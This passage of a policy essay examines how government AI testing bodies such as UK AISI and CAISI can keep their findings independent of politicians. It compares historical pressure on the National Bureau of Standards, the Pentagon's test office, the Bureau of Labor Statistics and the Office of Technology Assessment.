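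An adviser who understands the tests can explain a result to the prime minister within minutes and correct a misreading immediately. Transformer mentioned Leung's double role when it argued that UK AISI had more influence across government than CAISI had. UK AISI probably did have more influence, but it also has more money, publishes regularly and works closely with the NCSC, so it's hard to know how much the double role contributed.

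But Leung advised on economic growth as well as security. AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. Someone who helps to expand an industry and also leads the testing of its products has a conflict of interest, even if she handles it well. There is no sign that Leung's conflict affected any result. The institute now has a similar problem, because it shares an office with a Taskforce whose job is to spread AI through public services and the economy.

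The link also broke when one person stepped back. Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report.

Being close to Burnham's office did not guarantee UK AISI his attention either. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought AI was a peripheral issue for him when he took office. One of them argued that it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from the institute's directors to engage him fully. By then his office had been responsible for the institute for four months. The attack and the letter came within days of each other, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

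An evaluation body may also lose staff if it is moved. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. A standing invitation to relevant meetings would disrupt the institute less than a transfer and, unlike having one person hold two jobs, would continue after a resignation. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but 10 Downing Street did not mention a place for the institute when it announced the committee.

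### The democratic objection

In the same announcement, Burnham said that elected governments must shape AI's future. Evaluators judge how much risk is acceptable, but they aren't elected, and the public can't remove them if it disagrees. This matters more as their influence grows.

In the institute's letter to Burnham, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be "adequate" for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. Whether a technique is adequate depends partly on how much danger people will tolerate. The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. A safety standard sets out how safe a system must be, which is a political question as well as a technical one.

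The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *B* is the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking the model is better if

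*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is nine times the loss, a government should block any model that is more than 10% likely to be dangerous. If the harm and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. Suppose the evaluators think the probability is 30%. If they only call the model "dangerous", the minister can't tell that the word reflects their view of the harm and the loss as well as their tests. A minister with a different view might have released the model.

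Making findings legally binding would stop governments from ignoring them, but it would also strengthen the objection. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act would generally make the NSA's recommendations binding. An official's view of acceptable risk could then keep a product off the market.

In the 1940s, the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer argued about how officials should be held accountable. Friedrich thought that officials in technical jobs had to answer partly to fellow specialists, because only specialists could see whether they had ignored what was known. Finer replied that officials who answered mainly to their profession and their conscience had escaped democratic control, and that elected representatives should direct them in as much detail as was practical. For AI testing, Friedrich's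 view is more convincing on whether a test was sound, since few voters or ministers could tell, while Finer's is more convincing on how much risk the country should accept.

### Replies to the objection

The most natural reply is to separate measurement from decision. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave others to act on it. In the example above, the evaluators would report 30% and the minister would supply *H* and *B*.

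This handles much of the problem, but not all of it. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has to decide that the evidence for that number is good enough, so a smaller value judgment remains. For the largest risks from AI, there may be no credible number to report. UK AISI's directors described themselves as "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outrun human control, which is honest but gives the minister little to put into a formula. Separation also makes it easier to exclude evaluators from decisions about what their measurements mean, because nobody has to consult them if their job ends when they hand over the results.

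Evaluators could instead answer to several principals, such as the president, Congress and an official auditor. No single politician could then suppress a finding, and elected officials would still supervise the work. But principals who disagree may end up supervising very little. Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott showed in 1996 how this can happen. Suppose the strictness of a test programme runs from 0 to 10, and the president wants 2 while Congress wants 8. If the evaluators choose any level from 2 to 8, any change would displease either the president or Congress, so the two will not agree on one. The evaluators are therefore free to choose whichever level in that range they prefer.

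That model gives the president and Congress equal power to block a change, but in practice the president can act alone on many things. Members of both parties objected to the halt in CAISI's reports last summer, but the halt continued because the people who could reverse it worked for the president. The problem in Britain is that the prime minister's party usually controls the House of Commons, so adding Parliament as a principal may only add more people who agree with the prime minister.

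Leaders could also be required to explain publicly why they depart from the evaluators' findings. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 already requires ministers to publish their reasons if they set a national emissions limit that differs from the one their independent advisers recommended. This leaves the decision with ministers and lets voters judge their reasons.

A similar duty would have greatly improved the Fable decision. As Hoefer points out, the government's letter to Anthropic was not public, and almost everything known about the government's reasons was second-hand. Within days the press had reported at least four reasons: the workaround, the company's reaction, its failure to wait for the clearinghouse, and a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The last came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it. A signed statement would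 have committed the government to one account, which Congress could have compared with CAISI's results. Officials who have only a day to act could publish the statement two weeks later, with any secret details in an annex.

However, a minister can avoid the duty by not asking for a test, since there is then no finding to depart from. If the finding is secret, outsiders do not know that the minister has departed from it. A loosely worded law may also allow a minister to give only "national security" as a reason. The duty therefore needs to be combined with automatic testing, automatic publication of the findings, and a requirement to address each main finding.

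### Autonomy through reputation

Laws are not the only source of independence. Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, examined American agencies between 1862 and 1928 in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). Some of them regularly got their way even though politicians had the legal power to stop them. He traced this autonomy to three conditions:

1. The officials had aims of their own, distinct from those of politicians and organised interests.
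2. They had the skill and capacity to achieve those aims.
3. They had a reputation for doing something valuable that no other body could do, among supporters varied enough that no party or industry controlled them.

When all three held, politicians deferred to the agency because overruling it would have cost them too much support.

One of Carpenter's cases is Harvey Wiley, who became chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture in the early 1880s. In 1902 he began feeding preservatives such as borax to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. He built a following among women's clubs, doctors and state food officials, and in 1906 Congress passed a law that banned impure food and drugs and gave his bureau a central role. His reputation had taken more than 20 years to build, and it didn't win him every dispute. In 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a board of outside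 scientists to review the chemistry behind some of his rulings.

CAISSI partly meets the second condition. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, though there are very few of them. The third condition is much harder to meet. CAISSI is three years old, three people have led it in 2026, and it can't routinely publish the work that would build its reputation. It still shares results inside the government, so it could earn the respect of the NSA and other agencies. But their officials work for the same president and are unlikely to defend CAISSI in public.

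CAISSI has the beginnings of a varied coalition of supporters. A Republican senator and several Democrats have objected to the secrecy around AI testing, and OpenAI has lobbied for CAISSI to have more money. Ending the halt would have pleased all of them, but the White House seems to have faced few consequences for ignoring them. Few voters know what CAISSI does, and its supporters can't point to a dangerous American model that it caught.

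Publication lets an evaluator influence decisions outside government. A federal agency, for example, crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, so buyers can choose a safer car even if no minister reads the data. UK AISI has some of this influence, because companies and hospitals can act on its reports directly. If a British minister tried to silence it now, many people would notice. CAISSI needs a similar reputation to resist an order to stop publishing, but it has to publish to gain one. A legal duty to publish could solve this problem, because it would protect the reports before anybody had learned to rely on them. Until it has such a duty, CAISSI's best substitutes are joint assessments with UK AISI and public guides to testing.

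Reputation does not resolve the democratic objection and may strengthen it, because an agency that politicians dare not overrule has escaped some of their control. Concern for reputation can also distort the agency's judgment. In later work on the FDA, Carpenter argued that a regulator worries more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a good one, because the harm from a bad drug is easier to see and to blame on the regulator. AI evaluators who want to protect their reputations will similarly lean towards warnings, because a missed danger is more likely to come to light than a false alarm. They could make this bias easier to detect by publishing their past forecasts alongside the outcomes, including the warnings that came to nothing.

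## When protection failed in other technical agencies

Four American technical agencies were established by Congress in statute and had much longer records than CAISI. Politicians still forced out the heads of two, cut most of the staff of a third, and closed the fourth.

### The battery additive that cost a director his job

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. It was essentially a mixture of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, had tested such powders since the 1920s and found none that worked. According to NIST's own history of the affair, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, the bureau tried AD-X2 on 126 batteries between March 1952 and May 1953, partly because the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission suspected fraud. The bureau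 found no benefit.

Ritchie complained that the bureau had used the wrong procedure, so its director, Allen Astin, agreed to a public test using Ritchie's procedure with some changes. The staff treated half of the batteries at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from ten batteries and couldn't tell the treated ones from the rest. Ritchie rejected the result because of a rule about when to replace acid with water. Astin thought they had settled that rule a few days before the test, but nobody had written it down.

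Ritchie's distributors wrote to their senators, and 28 senators contacted the bureau in the second half of 1951. In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee released test results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a commentary by a chemist Ritchie had hired. The chemist wrote that the tests proved the additive's value beyond reasonable doubt. MIT had drawn no such conclusion, and the press release left out an MIT professor's comment that he couldn't connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. The bureau checked eight of MIT's findings and could confirm only one, that treated batteries made smaller bubbles when nearly flat.

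Sinclair Weeks became commerce secretary in January 1953 and promised a better climate for business. In late February the Post Office stopped Ritchie's mail on grounds of fraud, but Weeks helped get the order suspended within three days. On 4 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, told the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives while the department studied the matter. (The White House gave CAISI a similar instruction in 2026.) On 24 March Sheaffer asked for Astin's resignation. As the bureau's director, Astin served at the president's pleasure, but no administration had asked a director to resign before.

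Weeks told senators that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". Critics took this to mean that scientists should find whatever suited business. His better argument was that the bureau's findings could lead other agencies to stop a company's mail and advertising, even though the bureau had no regulatory powers, and that a small firm could hardly fight back if the bureau was wrong. NIST's history calls this analysis largely accurate. Many experienced mechanics also kept buying AD-X2, and the historian Martin (2025) thinks it was reasonable to ask why they hadn't noticed that it was useless. Astin answered that none of them had treated half of their batteries and left the other half alone for comparison.

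Weeks could have had the tests checked without removing Astin. Astin had already proposed outside reviews of both the bureau and its battery work, but Weeks hadn't replied.

Scientific societies protested the dismissal, and as many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to resign. Some of them were developing guided missiles, so losing them would have been a national security problem. The most effective pressure came privately from Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences. Weeks wanted the academy to review the battery tests, but Bronk refused unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) describes how Astin defended the bureau's values before some 500 physicists on 1 May. Weeks reinstated him permanently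 in August.

The Academy's committee reported on 30 October. It called the tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). The report vindicated the bureau, but Weeks had already changed his mind by then, so it cannot explain why he did. A separate committee on the bureau's work had been advising him during the summer, and the bureau's statutory Visiting Committee, a group of eminent scientists, had unanimously urged him to keep Astin.

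The scientists saved the director but not the finding. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in the same week that Weeks reinstated Astin, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own complaint in 1956. Ritchie kept his business. The bureau's publications on battery additives went into an attic, and as far as NIST's historian could tell, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing them. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), which was for restricted use, has a public-release stamp that appears to date from 2015. (The bureau also left an additive in three of six cells in its own power supply. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had 3.5% of the capacity of the others.)

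The bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products. It could do so without losing much of its work, because all such testing took only about 1% of its budget in 1952. CAISI, which now belongs to the same agency, does little except test commercial products and advise others on testing them, so a settlement like Astin's would leave it with almost no work.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the army had fielded or developed several weapons that failed badly. The office checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. It can't block a weapon, but it reports its findings to the defence secretary and Congress.

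On paper, the operational testing office is the best protected of the four agencies. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the president to choose a director without regard to party and with the Senate's consent. A president who removes the director must give Congress the reasons. The same section requires the armed services to hand over their test results promptly, lets the director send observers to tests, and entitles the director to enough professional staff to do the job.

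The Pentagon's testing office came under pressure before it had made any findings on Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. In late April 2025 the office added Golden Dome to the list of programmes it would oversee. Bertrand reports in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that within days Elon Musk's cost-cutting team asked to meet the office. Musk's company SpaceX was hoping for a role in Golden Dome. About a month after the office listed the programme, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office.

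Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It also ended contractor support within a week, put all the office's senior executives on leave and appointed a navy official to perform the director's duties. The office had no Senate-confirmed director at the time, so Hegseth could replace its leadership without triggering the duty to explain a director's removal to Congress.

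Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's spokesman denied any connection with Golden Dome. There was some overlap, since the armed services run their own operational tests. Hegseth also had a serious argument for speed, because people can also die when a weapon arrives late. In a speech that November, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he said he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in using them.

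The claim that the cuts were retaliatory rests on their timing and on unnamed officials, one of whom told Bertrand that the administration "only wants wins". Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, thought the cuts looked retaliatory. The Pentagon could have weakened this suspicion by publishing the review behind the memo. But Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in a letter that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

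Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in subjects they didn't know. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped the work of the contractor that managed the data.

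| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These figures come from GAO. Warren and Norcross cite a larger GAO figure of 126 authorised posts before the memo, so the initial cut was between two-thirds and three-quarters, depending on the count. The cyber team has almost recovered, but the team for land weapons has only about a quarter of its former posts.

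The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests, mergers or cancellations, but the timing of the Pentagon's announcement was odd. According to an October letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the Pentagon told her on 5 August 2025 that the list had 251 programmes, then removed 94 of them from the website two days later. The new list was dated 31 July, before the Pentagon gave Warren the figure of 251.

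The staff told GAO's auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times points out that nobody has confirmed a case, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller test office is less likely to find one.

Congress responded in its defence act for 2026, which required the secretary to request enough money each year for the office to do its work. Warren and Norcross concluded in August that this still wasn't happening. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains that when the executive disobeys a statute, Congress has no direct way to enforce it and has to use its control of money, its oversight powers or impeachment.

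By then the office had also become less open. On 30 July 2026 its new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026)). The worry is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a law requiring public reports should stop applying. Critics quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) saw the removal as part of an effort to reduce oversight while military spending grew. Removing the old reports will have limited effect because the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put up its own archive (POGO (2026)), but the group can't archive reports that the office hasn't released.

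### A weak jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later, President Trump ordered the dismissal of its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He said the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", as quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. PBS's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report* says he provided no evidence. The bureau confirmed the dismissal the same day, and Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025) reports that a longtime official, William Wiatrowski, took over as acting head.

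McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the statute lets the president end it early. The Senate had confirmed her with support from both parties, by 86 votes to 8, in January 2024. Hussein and Olson (2025) note in *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support* that JD Vance and Marco Rubio, now the vice-president and secretary of state, voted for her. The bureau is part of the Labor Department but operates without its direction, and career economists do nearly all its work.

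The data did have problems. *Trump orders firing of government labor data chief after jobs report* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes how the size of the revisions stunned investors. Fewer employers were answering the bureau's surveys than before the pandemic, and a president could reasonably want a commissioner who would fix this. But revisions are normal, because the bureau publishes an early estimate before many employers have replied and corrects it when they do. The commissioner doesn't compile the figures and sees them only when they are nearly final.

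Trump also accused McEntarfer of boosting Kamala Harris's chances in the 2024 election, as The Washington Times (2025) reports, but the bureau published weak job figures before the vote. In August 2024 it announced that it had probably overstated the previous year's job growth by 818,000, and its last monthly report before the election showed only 12,000 new jobs. Economists who had served presidents of both parties defended McEntarfer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025). They included William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term.

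The defence didn't get her job back, but it is encouraging that the bureau's staff kept publishing bad numbers, and worse ones, after their head was dismissed over them. The next monthly report showed just 22,000 new jobs and revised June to a small loss. Four days later the bureau announced that employers had probably added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had estimated.

On 11 August, Trump had chosen E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly report, as the next commissioner. He withdrew the nomination in September after opposition, including from some Republicans. So far, a lack of money has caused a larger gap in the statistics than the dismissal. The bureau couldn't conduct its household survey during the government shutdown that autumn, so there is no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

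The dismissal could still do harm that doesn't appear in the data. If the bureau reports excellent job growth under a new commissioner, some people will wonder whether the staff felt free to report anything else.

### The office that Congress closed

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress, so its staff had no reason to fear the president. Congress created it in 1972 to explain technical subjects such as nuclear waste, genetic testing and missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, chose the director and approved major studies. The office had about 200 staff and a yearly budget of about $22 million in its last years. It produced around 750 reports in total, which usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

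The OTA's most controversial work was on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, which concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts review it and then stood by it. Four years later, another OTA report warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time it was needed.

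No particular finding led to the closure. In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years, after promising to shrink the government. The new leaders wanted to cut Congress's own spending first. They also argued that OTA's studies took too long, often more than a year, and that members could get similar advice from the Congressional Research Service, GAO, the National Academies or scientists they knew.

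These complaints were reasonable. A careful report that arrives after the vote isn't much use to a legislator, and a party that intended to cut popular programmes had some reason to start with its own staff. But OTA accounted for only about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, and the alternatives weren't close substitutes. The Congressional Research Service mostly summarised existing work, and a scientist a member happened to know might have strong views.

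Some Republicans had long suspected the office of favouring Democrats, and its work on missile defence had added to the suspicion. It's hard to say how much this mattered. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA had become neutral to survive, because both parties sat on the committees it served. This earned it respect but few passionate supporters. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman on its board, led an effort to rescue it, and the House voted to keep a smaller version. The Senate didn't agree, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

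Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so the office still exists in statute without any staff. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive it, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. GAO began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019. This restored part of what Congress had lost, but only after several years in which the internet changed most of the subjects OTA had studied.

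### Which conditions made failure more likely

Six conditions could plausibly make a technical agency more vulnerable. In this table, "yes" means the condition was present.

| Case | No statute | One principal | Removable head | Finding contradicts a public commitment | No outside replication | No organised supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards, 1953 | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
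| Pentagon test office, 2025 | No | Partly | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | No |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| OTA, 1995 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly |
| CAISSI, 2026 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Partly |

All four agencies had a statute, so a statute clearly isn't enough to protect an agency. It may still affect the kind of damage a politician can do. None of the three agencies in the executive branch closed, and Hegseth justified his cuts by promising to keep the functions that the law required. CAISI has no legally required functions.

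Having a second principal helped less than one might expect. The test office reports to Congress as well as the secretary, but more than a year of complaints from members of Congress hadn't restored its staff. OTA's principals came from both parties and both chambers, and they closed it together. Outsiders had more success in 1953 because they controlled something that Weeks needed. Bronk could refuse to lend the Academy's name to a review, and the missile engineers could take better-paid jobs. A congressional committee that only writes letters has much less influence, although one that holds up a secretary's budget might do better.

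All four heads were removable, but this mattered directly only for Astin and McEntarfer. Hegseth didn't have to dismiss a director, and Congress didn't dismiss OTA's. If politicians couldn't remove the heads of these agencies, they might cut staff or budgets more often. Protecting the director of an office with 30 employees would still help, but the office couldn't do the work of 126 people.

The evidence on unwelcome findings is mixed. The jobs report contradicted Trump's public claims about the economy, and he said openly that he dismissed McEntarfer because of it. Weeks had promised to help business in general but had no policy on batteries. Golden Dome fits the condition only if the unnamed officials were right. OTA doesn't fit it at all, so an agency can get into trouble without having said anything new.

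Replication did little to stop the pressure on Astin, even though the army had tested AD-X2 on 200 batteries and found no benefit. MIT's work made things worse for a time, because Ritchie's supporters could present a minor effect as proof that the bureau was wrong. Outside checks are more useful for establishing afterwards whether a finding was correct. Employers' tax records, for example, eventually show whether the monthly jobs estimates were right. A second laboratory's results on an AI model would be similarly useful, but the laboratory should publish its own summary before a politician's staff can write one.

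Of these conditions, organised support comes closest to explaining why Astin returned. But McEntarfer also had prominent defenders, and she did not return. Her defenders could embarrass the president but had little else to bargain with. Her staff didn't threaten to leave in large numbers, and a president who distrusted the figures might not have minded if they had. CAISI's supporters are in a similar position. Its staff could easily find jobs in industry, but threatening to resign would work only if the government wanted to keep them.

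A seventh condition may be whether politicians can do their ordinary work without the agency. The Congressional Budget Office, the agency most like OTA, answered to the same Congress in 1995 and had also annoyed both parties. The new Republican leaders replaced its director but kept the office. Congress needs its cost estimates to apply the budget rules, whereas no rule required an OTA report before a vote. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two agencies, and the budget office also had the advantage of working to Congress's timetable. But it suggests evaluators would be harder to close if the government couldn't buy or approve a model without their report.

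### Protections that existed only on paper

| Protection | Agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year term | Bureau of Labor Statistics | The president ended it after a year and a half |
| Duty to tell Congress why the director was removed | Pentagon test office | The post was vacant, so the duty didn't apply |
| Right to enough staff | Pentagon test office | The secretary decided that 30 civilians were enough |
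| Duty to produce public reports | Pentagon test office | The director put the reports behind a military login |
| Board with equal numbers from each party | OTA | Congress stopped the money |

Most of these protections failed because someone could comply with the wording, or claim to, and still do the harm it was meant to prevent. The requirement for "enough staff", for example, would have been harder to evade if the law had set a minimum number or tied the number to the length of the oversight list. Either would also have been less flexible, and a minimum of 126 might have looked too high if the Pentagon had later bought fewer weapons. Vacancies are a simpler problem. A duty to explain removals should also apply when a politician replaces an acting head, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid the duty is to leave the permanent job unfilled.

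Some less formal protections worked better. The BLS publishes on dates announced well in advance, so after McEntarfer's dismissal anyone could have seen if the next report was late. Its staff also had methods that didn't depend on who was commissioner. In 1953, when the Commerce Department impounded the National Bureau of Standards' circular on battery additives, the head of the bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data. In 2026, POGO did much the same for the weapons reports. Copies held by other people cost almost nothing, and a minister can't recall them. For AI tests, the copies would have to leave out dangerous details.

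### Four failures are not a sample

These cases are famous because they went wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often protection fails. They also can't show that any condition in the table caused a failure. Suppose there are 100 technical agencies, 90 of them have removable heads, and four fail purely at random. The chance that all four have removable heads is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 65%

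So every entry in the column could be "yes" even if removable heads made no difference. Even if each of the six conditions were simply present or absent, the four cases would cover at most four of the 64 possible combinations. The two cases from 2025 also happened under one administration within about nine weeks, so they may reflect that administration more than anything about the agencies.

The column on supporters has a different bias, which probably makes organised supporters look less important than they are. People know about Astin because scientists protested. If a politician quietly persuades an agency without organised supporters to drop a finding, there may be no hearing, news story or other record for a historian to find.

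It would be more informative to compare agencies that published equally unwelcome findings and see which ones suffered for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics allows a small comparison of this kind. Its large downward revision in August 2024 was bad news for President Biden's party less than three months before an election. Nobody lost their job, though the bureau had the same statute, commissioner and legal exposure as it did a year later.
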